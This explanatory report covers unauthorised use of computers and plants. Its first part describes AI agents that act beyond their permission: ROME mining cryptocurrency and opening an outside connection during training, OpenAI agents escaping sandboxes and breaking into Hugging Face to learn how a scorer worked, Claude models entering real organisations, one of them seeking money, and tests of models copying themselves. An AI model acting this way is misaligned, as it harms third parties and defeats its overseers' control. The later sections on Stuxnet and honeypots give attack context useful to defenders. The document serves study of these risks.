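People ran and profited from the botnets, mining operations and resale businesses described so far. Since late 2025, AI developers have also reported AI agents that used computers in ways nobody had authorised. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands on a computer, read the results and work through a task in many steps. Almost all the evidence comes from the developers, who hold the logs and have reputations to protect. Their reports also differ on whether an agent put the computing to productive use or only gained access to it.

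### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

The clearest report of productive use concerns ROME, a coding agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team described the incident in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on how it trained the model. The training included reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and software adjusts it towards behaviour that scored well. Each attempt ran in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to isolate the agent from other systems.

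Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of rule violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team training the agent first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network or a break-in from outside. When the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs, the team compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

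According to the team, the agent diverted graphics processors (GPUs) from training to mining, which raised the team's costs. It also opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone bypass part of the firewall's protection. Neither action was requested in the task instructions or needed to complete the tasks.

The team had already given ROME a computer with processors, electricity and a network connection, so it did not have to break into the processors it used for mining. The case is more like an employee mining on an office server than a TeamTNT break-in.

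The team's description of the incident does not give the amount mined, the currency, the number of processors or how long the mining lasted. It also does not identify the account meant to receive the coins, so readers cannot tell whether the mining earned anything, or for whom.

The matching times are good evidence that the agent's activity caused the traffic, but they don't show how. Software that an agent downloads can contain a hidden miner, and running it would set off alerts at the same times. The team's reading of the logs counts against this explanation, but its account includes no excerpts for others to check. No outside researchers appear to have examined the logs, and nobody seems to have published a challenge or a fuller explanation since.

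### What news reports added about motive

The team calls the mining and the outside connection "instrumental side effects" of the agent's use of tools during training. The phrase is ambiguous because an instrumental action normally serves a further goal, while a side effect need not serve any. The team does not name a goal that mining served.

Some later accounts supplied a motive. Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, wrote that ROME had apparently determined that more computing and money would help it complete its tasks. grith's *Alibaba's AI Agent Hijacked GPUs and Dug Reverse SSH Tunnels*, a blog post from a company preparing to launch security software for coding agents, states that the agent "decided, on its own" to mine and that it got into cloud billing accounts. The team's account of the incident contains neither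 claim. Elsewhere, *Let It Flow* lists billing management among the simulated systems on which the team trained models to use tools.

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* describes the mining only as an attempt, despite its headline. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios' request for comment. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*, an entry in a public database, also covers the incident but is not independent confirmation. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the reasons given for classifying the case concern other events, including a lawsuit over a chatbot.

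Knowing the motive would help predict what such an agent would do next. An agent that mines because it has worked out that money is useful would probably look for money in other ways if a firewall stopped the mining. But ROME may have started a miner without any such plan. Its training data included command-line sessions collected from developer forums, and mining programs are common in public code, so it could have run one while trying out many commands. Nobody has tested this explanation either.

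### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some of the tasks may have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

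The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Most agents already had the right code, according to OpenAI, but many expected the scorer to reject it because they had obtained it by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not in fact check how they had obtained it.

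METR's investigation is the closest thing to an outside check. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and read transcripts of the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for AI models. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. The investigators had far too much material to read by hand, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

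The agents ran commands on 41 servers in Hugging Face's own systems and gained administrator rights in several places. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they used this access to explore the network and copy login credentials, data and four private code repositories. The agents stole information from the servers but made little other use of them.

Agents did use some other outside systems. They took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it to relay traffic and to reach Hugging Face. Modal said its own platform was not compromised. From 9 to 13 July, agents also stored credentials, data and attack software in a user's account at a company that OpenAI does not name. In an apparently unconnected episode in May, an agent used someone else's Hugging Face credentials to set up a small relay program there.

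Kimwolf's customers pay to have traffic relayed, so these hijackings were productive, though they were small and mostly supported further intrusion. OpenAI's summary mentions no mining, no agent that copied itself elsewhere and no AI model run on Hugging Face's processors.

The agents drew far more heavily on OpenAI's own computing. OpenAI had set aside computing for each agent's own task, and by sharing discoveries the agents pooled it for joint projects. METR found that some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group. As with ROME, the developer paid for computing that its agents used for something else.

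OpenAI was slow to recognise the problem even though it had monitoring tools that the owner of a television box lacks. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the same activity, but those on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents used one of OpenAI's internal services so heavily that it failed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

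### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes six runs in which the company's Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them with access.

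Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one organisation and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued even after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model collected that company's credentials and used them to go further. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the test.

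Anthropic does not describe any outside computer doing continuing work for a model. Even the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's code were useful to it only as possible sources of information, and none of the models copied itself out of the test. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions, so a quick response by the victims was not the reason the models made no productive use of the computers.

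Mythos 5 also tried to get money. It needed a phone number to open an email account, and it tried several ways to get money to pay for a number. These all failed, and it then found an email provider that did not require one. The transcript shows which step in the assigned task led to the attempt to get money. The ROME team published nothing comparable about the mining.

Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and regards the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Anthropic sells the models and so has an interest in this reading, but the false statement about internet access makes it plausible for much of what happened. The reading fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model kept attacking a company it had identified as real. In two of its four runs, it continued on the reasoning that the company must be part of the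 exercise.

### Tests of whether models can copy themselves

An agent could use another computer directly by running a second copy of itself there. After gaining access, the agent has to transfer the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and then start the software that runs them. Researchers call the whole process self-replication.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to test the separate skills needed for a model to replicate itself, such as obtaining computing and copying weights. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models were improving at several of these skills in the third quarter of 2025, but only in controlled, simplified environments. RepliBench simulates many outside services, such as payment processors and cloud providers. AISI treats failure on the tasks as evidence that a model can't replicate itself, but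 does not claim that a model that passed every task could do so.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process. The researchers, who work with Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, instructed an agent to break into a second machine and set up a working AI model there. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests. Qwen models, whose weights are publicly available, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

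| Model giving the commands | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Share of all runs, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0% |

Air and colleagues report the percentages in the middle column, which are the better measure of ability. The right-hand column, calculated from their counts, is closer to what someone would get by giving the instruction once. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs.

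Gaining control of the target was often easier than producing a working copy of the model. Qwen3.6-35B gained full control in 81% of its runs but produced a working copy in only 13%. Qwen3.5-122B gained control in 64%, and the largest drop in success came when a second agent had to take over and find the model's files. So even on a general-purpose machine, an intruder needs some skill to produce anything useful after gaining access.

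In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next machine, and all three transfers took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Such chains probably succeed much less often than single transfers. In tests of single steps, the larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If the steps were independent, about one attempt in a thousand would complete all three.

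The targets were also easy. Each had one deliberate, easily exploited weakness and no further defences, and the agent did not have to search the internet for its next target. Every machine in the four-country experiment already had a suitable GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Because the researchers told the agents to replicate, the success rates measure ability, not how often a model would try this unprompted.

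Better-defended computers may not stay safe from AI agents for long. The comparable success rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face also found previously unknown weaknesses in a working company's systems, which is much harder than anything in Palisade's test. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about agents spreading on their own.

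*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested whether 21 models would replicate without a direct order in situations where extra copies might help, such as keeping a service running while demand changed. Qwen-2.5-72b started copies in every run and always made more than three, the study's threshold for excess. Llama-3.1-405b started copies in 80% of runs and exceeded the threshold in 40%, while small models from the same two families never replicated. Since extra copies served the assigned job, these results are better evidence of poor restraint than of an independent drive to spread.

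### What a large model needs to run

A copied model can run only on a machine with enough memory to hold it. If a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each is compressed to four bits (half a byte), the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The model also needs some working memory for the text it is processing.

The table compares three kinds of machine, using typical round figures. The television box is assumed to have 2 gigabytes of memory and to need half of it for its own software. The gaming PC has a graphics card with 16 gigabytes, and the server has eight GPUs of the size used in Palisade's experiment.

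| Machine | Memory available for the model | Machines needed for 500 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Television box | 1 GB | 500 |
| Gaming PC | 16 GB | 32 |
| Data-centre server | 640 GB | 1 |

By this count, a botnet of two million television boxes has enough memory for 4,000 copies of the model, but getting the boxes to work together is difficult. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes data through a long series of layers, and it can't start the next token until it has finished the current one. If 32 gaming PCs each hold a few layers, the data for each token has to pass through all 32 in turn.

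Inside a server, passing data from one processor to the next takes a tiny fraction of a second. Between two homes it might take 30 milliseconds. The 32 steps needed for each token would take almost a second, so the PCs would need more than six minutes for an answer of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, even if their own calculations took no time. With 500 television boxes, the same answer would take at least 100 minutes. In practice it would take longer, because the boxes have weak processors and because large models generally have fewer than 500 layers, so several boxes would have to share a single layer and exchange results more often.

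Faster broadband would help only a little, because each step sends a small amount of data and most of the delay is travel time. The operator could keep the PCs busier by working on many answers at once, each at a different point in the chain. That would raise total output but wouldn't make any single answer arrive sooner. An agent that has to read the result of one command before choosing the next would still spend most of its time waiting.

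Home devices also go offline when people switch them off. If each of the 32 PCs were available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 32 would be available at once only 19% of the time. For 500 boxes, the chance is practically zero. The operator could keep spare copies of each part of the model on other devices, but would then have to hijack more devices and manage the replacements.

Moving the model over a home connection is also slow. Uploading 500 gigabytes takes about three days at 15 megabits a second, but less than seven minutes over a data-centre connection at 10 gigabits a second. An intruder with a trillion-parameter model therefore has good reason to prefer one large server to hundreds of household devices. Such servers are much scarcer and more expensive than television boxes.

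Smaller models need less memory. If compressed to four bits per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that spread through four countries would need about 13.5 gigabytes for its weights, which would just fit on the gaming PC's graphics card. But Air and colleagues ran it on a GPU with five times as much memory, and compression can make a model less capable, so it might not reach the same 33% success rate on a home computer.

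## A decoy factory and what its intruders did

In 2019 the security company Trend Micro built a decoy factory where intruders could choose between computers and machines that make physical goods, a choice none of the intruders described so far had to make. It put ordinary computers and plant controls on the same network, protected them poorly and recorded what visitors did for 240 days. Visitors tried to put a computer to work in nine of the 30 intrusions, but never tried to have the plant make something. This is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison between the two kinds of machine, although the decoy's design limits what the comparison can prove.

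### The invented company

*Caught in the Act* describes how Hilt, Maggi and colleagues invented MeTech, a small firm that supposedly built industrial prototypes for large, unnamed customers in the military, aviation and manufacturing. MeTech had a website, two US phone numbers with a recorded receptionist, and four employees with computer-generated faces. The researchers wanted it to look like a firm that did valuable work and gave little thought to security. According to Trend Micro's *Fake Company, Real Threats Part 1*, the decoy had to deceive both people and the automated scanners that attackers use to find targets, because some scanners label suspicious systems as honeypots.

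The factory had four real PLCs: one from Siemens, two from Allen-Bradley and one from Omron. They controlled a simulated agitator (a mixing machine), burner, conveyor belt and palletizer, which stacks goods on pallets with a robot arm. The PLCs' programs generated readings for the motors and heaters, with small random fluctuations, so that the control screen looked like that of a working production line.

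Three virtual machines and a file server completed the network. One virtual machine ran the line's control screen, or human-machine interface. Another was a workstation for programming the robot and displayed a 3D simulation of its arm. The third was the engineering workstation, where staff would write programs for the PLCs.

The team made the security weak on purpose. Three of the PLCs answered requests from the internet. Visitors could operate the robot workstation remotely without a password, and several machines shared one administrator password. The team also posted supposedly leaked details of the network on a public website. Hilt and colleagues admit that they had to do almost everything wrong to attract so much attention, but they point out that small businesses without security staff often make the same mistakes.

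### Thirty intrusions

Trend Micro counted 30 intrusions between 6 May and 31 December 2019, about one every eight days. The first two columns below follow its classification.

| What the visitor did | Intrusions | What the visitor stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mined cryptocurrency, or tried to | 5 | Coins |
| Used the system as a relay for attacks elsewhere | 4 | The use of MeTech's internet address |
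| Installed ransomware | 2 | A ransom |
| Faked a ransomware attack | 2 | A ransom |
| Changed or operated settings | 8 | Unclear |
| Downloaded programs | 5 | Unclear |
| Looked around | 2 | Unclear |
| Warned the owner | 2 | Nothing |

One person was behind at least four of the five mining events. This person installed a Monero miner on 24 July, returned on 30 July and 2 August to get it running again, and tried again in October but failed because the researchers had blocked the address that supplied the software. The other event, in September, was an attempt to download a different miner, so the timeline shows only one person actually mining. The researchers were surprised that anyone would mine on a single virtual machine, but reasoned that the same person could earn well by mining on many others.

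The four relay cases appear to be the four frauds in the timeline. One visitor used MeTech's computer to log in to a stranger's airline account and turn the air miles into gift cards. Others used it for what looked like phone fraud and for a failed attempt to get credit through an online payments account. *Faking a Factory* (Perine 2020), a set of conference slides by one of the researchers, concludes that attackers seemed more interested in using the clean internet address than in disrupting production. Kimwolf's customers were also paying to use clean internet addresses when they rented television boxes.

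Visitors took much less interest in MeTech's industrial equipment. The researchers examined the traffic to the three exposed PLCs and found identification requests of the kind scanning tools send, plus some random data sent to one of the Allen-Bradley units. They describe no attempt to reprogram a PLC over the internet. No one attacked the engineering workstation either, although it had the same administrator password as the machines visitors were already using. To make the line do something new, an intruder would have needed to rewrite the PLCs' programs, and that workstation was the obvious place to do it.

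Six intrusions nevertheless stopped the factory. Two were the ransomware attacks, and in the other four the intruder changed or operated settings. Trend Micro concludes that the intruders hadn't set out to enter a factory.

It also reports that nobody stole any data, which is probably too confident. In October an intruder collected the passwords saved in the robot workstation's web browser, and a few minutes later the workstation began contacting an outside server. Hilt and colleagues still didn't know what the workstation had sent when they published their paper.

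### The visitors who ran the line

Visitors came closest to using the plant in December. On the 10th, one started the factory, stopped the conveyor belt and then the whole factory, and closed the window. The same visitor returned the next day, started the palletizer and opened the log of an optical sensor. On the 13th, a visitor tried out the control screen, shut the factory down, locked the screen and left.

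These visitors ran the production line, but none of them tried to change what it was making, and their most likely motive seems to be curiosity. Still, Trend Micro's *サイバー攻撃おとり調査(後編)*, a Japanese account of the results, warns that such a visitor could accidentally stop a factory by pressing the wrong button.

### The extortionist's free sample

On 22 September an intruder looked through the shared files, closed the robot program and installed ransomware. The researchers answered the ransom note posing as a MeTech employee. Dark Reading's *Elaborate Honeypot 'Factory' Network Hit with Ransomware, RAT, and Cryptojacking* (2020) quotes one of their emails, in which they complained that the company was in the middle of a production run for an important client and couldn't use its robot. The extortionist demanded $10,000 in bitcoin, announced when the working day was over, and eventually came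 down to $6,000. The researchers restored the machines from backups and never paid.

During the haggling, the people running the decoy asked for proof that the extortionist could unlock the files. The extortionist told them to send one unimportant file as a test. They sent the program for the PLC that ran the conveyor belt, and the extortionist unlocked it and sent it back for free.

Trend Micro takes this as a sign that the extortionist knew little about factories, since a victim who has recovered the most important file has less reason to pay. That is plausible, but the extortionist may not have looked at the file. The file may also have mattered less than Trend Micro suggests. A PLC keeps its own copy of its program, and Stephen Hilt, the paper's lead author, told Dark Reading that the attack did not affect the PLCs. MeTech lost the screen that showed what the plant was doing, and as a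 result lost four days of fictitious production.

The intruder who faked a ransomware attack in November knew even less. This person only renamed the files, including the robot software's folder, took some time to do it, and left a note asking for $750. Two days later, the same intruder apparently returned, deleted documents and left the screen full of pornographic websites. The robot's software was useful to both extortionists only because the owner would want it back.

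### How far the result can be trusted

MeTech's website advertised prototypes, but the decoy had no product, stock, raw materials or real motors. The experiment can therefore show whether intruders would try to use a plant for production, but not how far they would get. Some intruders may have looked at the screens, seen nothing worth having and gone back to the web browser.

It is also unclear how long visitors could operate the line. At first they could see the remote screens but not control them. After about a month the team opened the robot workstation to remote control, apparently leaving the control screen (the human-machine interface) closed to see whether anyone would move from one machine to the next. The timeline has an unexplained entry on 5 December, "Switched VNC". VNC is the remote-desktop system the decoy used, and a visitor first ran the line five days later. If the entry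 marks the day the control screen opened, visitors had direct use of it for less than four weeks of the eight months. They may have had some access earlier, because an intruder closed a control-screen program in August.

The number of intruders was also small, at most 22 different people after excluding the two friendly warnings and the repeat visits identified in the timeline. If one in twenty such intruders would try to make a plant produce something for them, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that none of these 22 did. The sample is large enough to rule out production as a common aim among people who get into badly protected factories, but not as a rare one.

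Most of the 22 were also unskilled. Trend Micro's *サイバー犯罪者の三大分類*, a Japanese article on types of cybercriminal, rates 19 of the first 20 incidents as "low-end" crime, committed by opportunists who look for easy money without choosing a particular target. It rates one ransomware attack as more capable and none as state-backed. Martin Rösler, another of the researchers, says there that most criminals see a factory as just one more internet address. A group that wanted particular goods would presumably have chosen a plant that made them rather than MeTech. Hilt told Dark Reading that the team can't rule out targeted attacks that failed early.

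A different decoy might have produced different numbers. In 2013, Trend Micro's imitation of a water system attracted 39 attacks, 12 of which the company judged to be targeted. Hilt thinks the later decline is partly due to volunteers who now find and report exposed equipment. One of them, Dan Tentler, found MeTech in August and alerted the authorities, so the team had to tell him it was a decoy.

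The finding about the computers is firmer. The researchers blocked addresses involved in fraud and mining, which probably reduced the number of visitors who used the computers this way. Those visitors didn't need to know anything about MeTech's business, because its computers could mine coins and relay traffic as well as anyone else's.

### Miners in working plants

Intruders have also left mining software in real industrial sites. In February 2018 the security company Radiflow (2018) announced what it called the first documented case of its kind, a Monero miner on several servers in the control network of a water utility's waste-water site. eWeek's *Water Utility in Europe Hit by Cryptocurrency Malware Mining Attack* (2018) adds that the miner had been there for about three weeks. The first infected machine was a human-machine interface running Windows XP, an operating system from 2001.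 Radiflow suspected that an operator had opened a web browser on it and clicked a malicious advertisement.

Radiflow did not know how much the miner had earned or whether anyone had deliberately targeted the utility with it. If the theory about the advertisement is right, the person who collected the coins may never have known that the computer belonged to a waste-water plant. Neither account suggests that the intruder tried to operate the pumps or valves.

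Radiflow warned that mining could slow the screens operators rely on and delay their response to a fault. But its technology chief told eWeek that the staff might not have noticed the slowdown on their own. Radiflow sells the monitoring system that detected the miner, so it had an interest in stressing that miners are dangerous and hard to spot. The case still shows that a miner can run for weeks on a plant's computers without anyone on site reporting a problem.

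Attempts like this are fairly common. Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial research team of the Russian security company Kaspersky, reports in *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q2 2026* (2026) that Kaspersky software blocked Windows mining programs on 0.48% of the industrial control computers it protects, down from 0.59% in the previous quarter, and ransomware on 0.16%. In the first quarter of 2026, the share of such computers with blocked miners more than doubled in Western European manufacturing (Kaspersky ICS CERT, 2026).

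These percentages count attempts that failed. They don't show how many miners were running on computers without security software, or whether the people behind them meant to reach a plant. The comparison with ransomware is also rough, since ransomware gangs often switch off security software before installing anything it could block.

### Intruders who came for the controls

The intruders at MeTech mostly ignored the plant and used the computer. In September 2025, a pro-Russian group called TwoNet instead tampered with the controls of another decoy, an imitation water treatment plant built by the security company Forescout. The intruder logged in to the control screen with the default password. Over about a day, the intruder put a boast on the login page, disconnected the PLCs from the display, changed set points, and turned off logs and alarms, but made no attempt to take over the computer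 running the control screen. TwoNet then claimed on Telegram that it had attacked a real site.

TwoNet knew it was dealing with a water plant and chose to use the controls, so its behaviour provides some evidence about deliberate interference that MeTech's indifferent visitors did not. The group wanted publicity. It also advertised ransomware and hacking services, and a spectacular claim may have helped it find customers.

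Other intruders in Forescout's decoys stopped a PLC or switched its outputs on and off. Forescout does not describe anyone trying to obtain something from the process. A water plant is a poor test of whether intruders would try, because its main product is piped to the surrounding town. The industrial security commentator Dale Peterson (2025) also called the decoy "a very soft target", so we may learn little from its intruders about people who can enter a well-defended plant.

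Attacks on real sites show a similar pattern. Claroty (2026), another security company, analysed more than 200 attacks on internet-connected physical systems over 12 months. In 82% of them, the attackers used the same kind of remote-desktop connection that Trend Micro had left open at MeTech, and 66% involved a compromised control screen or supervisory system. The openings that MeTech offered in 2019 were still realistic seven years later. But the attacks Claroty studied had mainly political or social motives, and people with such motives would want attention or damage rather than goods.

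The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed nearly 700 plant staff in 2026, and 34% of their organisations had recorded an incident in the past year. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) lists stolen login credentials and ransomware as the most common types, at 31% each. The share reporting theft of intellectual property rose from 6% to 31%. A thief can steal product designs over the network and have the goods made elsewhere, without using the victim's machines.

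The article doesn't mention a plant that worked for an outsider, but respondents can report only what they have noticed. Only 13% said they could fully track an attack as it moved through their office and plant systems.

Some intruders do understand the machinery they reach well enough to sabotage it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an attack on an Israeli food producer in which the intruder forced open particular valves in the refrigeration system, flooding the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroying them. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. Kaspersky's researchers, who include the case in their review of the second quarter of 2026, call many other attempts to tamper with industrial equipment "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

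## Stuxnet and the limits of controlling a plant

Most of the intruders at MeTech knew little about industrial equipment, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what an expert could get from a plant. Stuxnet, malicious software that a Belarusian antivirus company came across in 2010, is a better test. It could secretly take over machines at Iran's uranium enrichment plant near Natanz and damage them. Its creators apparently wanted to slow Iran's nuclear programme, not to obtain uranium, so their getting none proves little. But the public evidence about Natanz is enough to work out whether the same control could have made the plant produce uranium for them.

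### How the plant enriched uranium

Reactors and nuclear weapons depend on uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. An enrichment plant raises that share. At Natanz, thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas very fast to separate out the lighter uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many of them into a cascade, which passes the gas through a series of stages. Enriched gas, the product, leaves at one end, and depleted gas, the tails, leaves at the other. At the time of the attacks, each cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, according to *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a detailed analysis by the industrial security consultant Langner (2013).

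Iran's centrifuges followed an old European design and often broke. The Iranians made replacements faster than the centrifuges failed, and built a protection system to keep the plant running despite the failures. Valves cut off a vibrating centrifuge so that staff could replace it while its neighbours kept spinning, and other valves released excess gas pressure.

### How Stuxnet damaged centrifuges

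An early version of Stuxnet used this protection system to attack the centrifuges. It closed valves so that gas kept flowing into a cascade but couldn't get out, and the rising pressure strained the spinning rotors. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that studies nuclear programmes, says this version targeted six of the 18 cascades in a module and was apparently active by late 2007.

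To hide the attack, the software recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the control room's screens and alarms showed nothing wrong. Langner thinks the attackers deliberately avoided causing hundreds of failures at once, because that would have led Iranian engineers to the cause. Rotors that wore out early would have looked like the plant's usual problems.

In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method, changing the centrifuges' speed. The new version commanded them to spin about a third faster than normal for 15 minutes. About a month later it commanded them to slow almost to a stop and speed up again, which took 50 minutes. Langner found that this version didn't replay recorded readings, although many accounts say it did. Instead, it suspended the controller's normal program, so any screen that took its figures from the controller would have kept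 displaying the last speed. Since the speed hardly changes in normal operation, a frozen figure looked right. Staff in the hall who took off their ear protection might still have heard the machines slow down.

### How many centrifuges Iran lost

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the plant's total, in late 2009 or early 2010, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), an early assessment from the same institute. The assessment used reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body whose inspectors monitored the site. A Washington Post report, *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* (Warrick), gives a similar figure of 900 to 1,000, citing two unnamed diplomats. The diplomats had also seen IAEA records, so the two figures are not independent.

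Some of those centrifuges would have broken without Stuxnet. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that failure rates could reach 10% a year. At that rate, roughly 430 of the about 8,700 installed centrifuges would fail in six months, leaving fewer than 600 failures potentially attributable to Stuxnet.

Even the link between Stuxnet and the centrifuge failures is an inference. Albright and colleagues considered badly made parts as another explanation, and could not confirm that the plant used the motor controls the software looked for. Iran's president admitted only that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". The Institute for Science and International Security (2011) later stated without such reservations that the malware had led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges. Two years later, Langner still considered the damage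 unclear.

Despite the losses, the plant's output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, partly because staff quickly replaced broken machines. In mid-November 2010 Iran temporarily halted enrichment there without giving a reason, and Albright and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was damage from Stuxnet or an attempt to remove it. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back by two years, but Warrick quotes a draft by the institute saying that Stuxnet did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium.

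### What the operation required

The attackers needed detailed knowledge of one plant. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, a 2011 analysis by the security company Symantec, points out that each PLC has its own configuration, so the attackers would have needed the plant's design documents. It suggests that an insider or an earlier piece of malware stole them. The software is good evidence that the attackers had this knowledge, because it acted only when it found particular equipment. Such specific targeting could also fail if the plant changed. Langner notes that changing the number of centrifuges per cascade would have made the pressure attack useless, and Iran later made such changes.

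The evidence that the attackers rehearsed is weaker. Langner infers from the software's design, as an engineer, that they must have tested their methods on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, since empty centrifuges respond differently. Schneier's *More Stuxnet News* recounts a New York Times report that Israel had spun centrifuges at its Dimona nuclear site that were "virtually identical" to Iran's, and that Stuxnet was a joint Israeli-American project. The account of a rehearsal fits Langner's reasoning but relies on unnamed experts. When Warrick wrote in early 2011, Israeli and American officials had acknowledged only that Iran's programme seemed to have had technical setbacks.

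In a scenario it labels as speculation, Symantec estimated that developing Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, or two and a half to five person-years, not counting testers and managers. The campaign lasted much longer, since the pressure attack was apparently running by late 2007 and new versions were still spreading in 2010. By comparison, TeamTNT's mining operation may have been the work of one man.

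Getting in was difficult too, because the plant's control systems had no internet connection. Symantec traced about 12,000 infections from 2009 and 2010 back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. Langner believes contractors unknowingly carried the software into the plant on laptops and USB sticks. Warrick reports that the five were companies with no direct ties to the nuclear programme, so how the software got from them into the plant remains uncertain.

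By late September 2010, Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers worldwide. A botnet operator could have rented out their internet connections, but Stuxnet's creators could use nearly all of them only to spread the software or gather information, because the attack worked only on a plant built like Natanz.

Langner expects later attacks to be cheaper. Many power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment, so an attacker could reuse knowledge of one plant to attack another. He also estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding it. An attacker who wants publicity can skip that work, but one who wanted goods from the plant would have to stay hidden for as long as production lasted.

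### Could the plant have enriched uranium for the attackers?

The attackers almost certainly could not have obtained enriched uranium by controlling the machines alone. Natanz was already making it from gas that Iran supplied, so they would not have had to change what the plant produced. But they would have had to get the material out of a guarded building whose contents UN inspectors tracked, and no command to a controller could do that. If they had accomplices who could carry the uranium out, they would hardly have needed to hijack the plant, because they could have stolen what it was already making.

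Feed material was the easiest part because Iran provided the uranium gas, just as the owner of a hacked server provides the electricity. The controllers could change how gas moved through the cascades, but they couldn't bring more into the building. Any uranium the attackers took would therefore have come out of Iran's own supply and left a gap in its accounts.

The attackers could have changed what the plant produced only within narrow limits. In this period the plant enriched uranium to less than 5%, a level suited to power reactors. Engineers arrange the cascades differently to make higher grades efficiently, but welded pipes fixed the arrangement at Natanz. Software could shut off individual centrifuges, but it couldn't add connections between pipes. Langner judged that changing the arrangement would have taken major pipework, which inspectors would most likely have noticed.

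By 2012 Iran had added valves that Langner thought would have let it shorten a cascade without new pipework. If the control system operated those valves, a later intruder would have had more arrangements to choose from, but only ones that Iran's engineers had built. Similarly, an intruder on the bottling line with parts for three neck sizes could choose only among those three.

The plant's staff would have been a bigger problem for a hijacker who wanted enriched uranium than for a saboteur. Stuxnet's speed attack disturbed the centrifuges for 65 minutes in a cycle of about 54 days, or less than 0.1% of the time. Enrichment has to run steadily for weeks, and the hijacker would have depended on Iranian workers throughout to replace broken centrifuges, restart cascades and respond to changes in pressure. Fake readings would have made this harder, because workers can't correct a fault that their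 screens don't show. The hijacker would therefore have had to leave the readings mostly accurate, and the staff might then have noticed that some of the product was being diverted.

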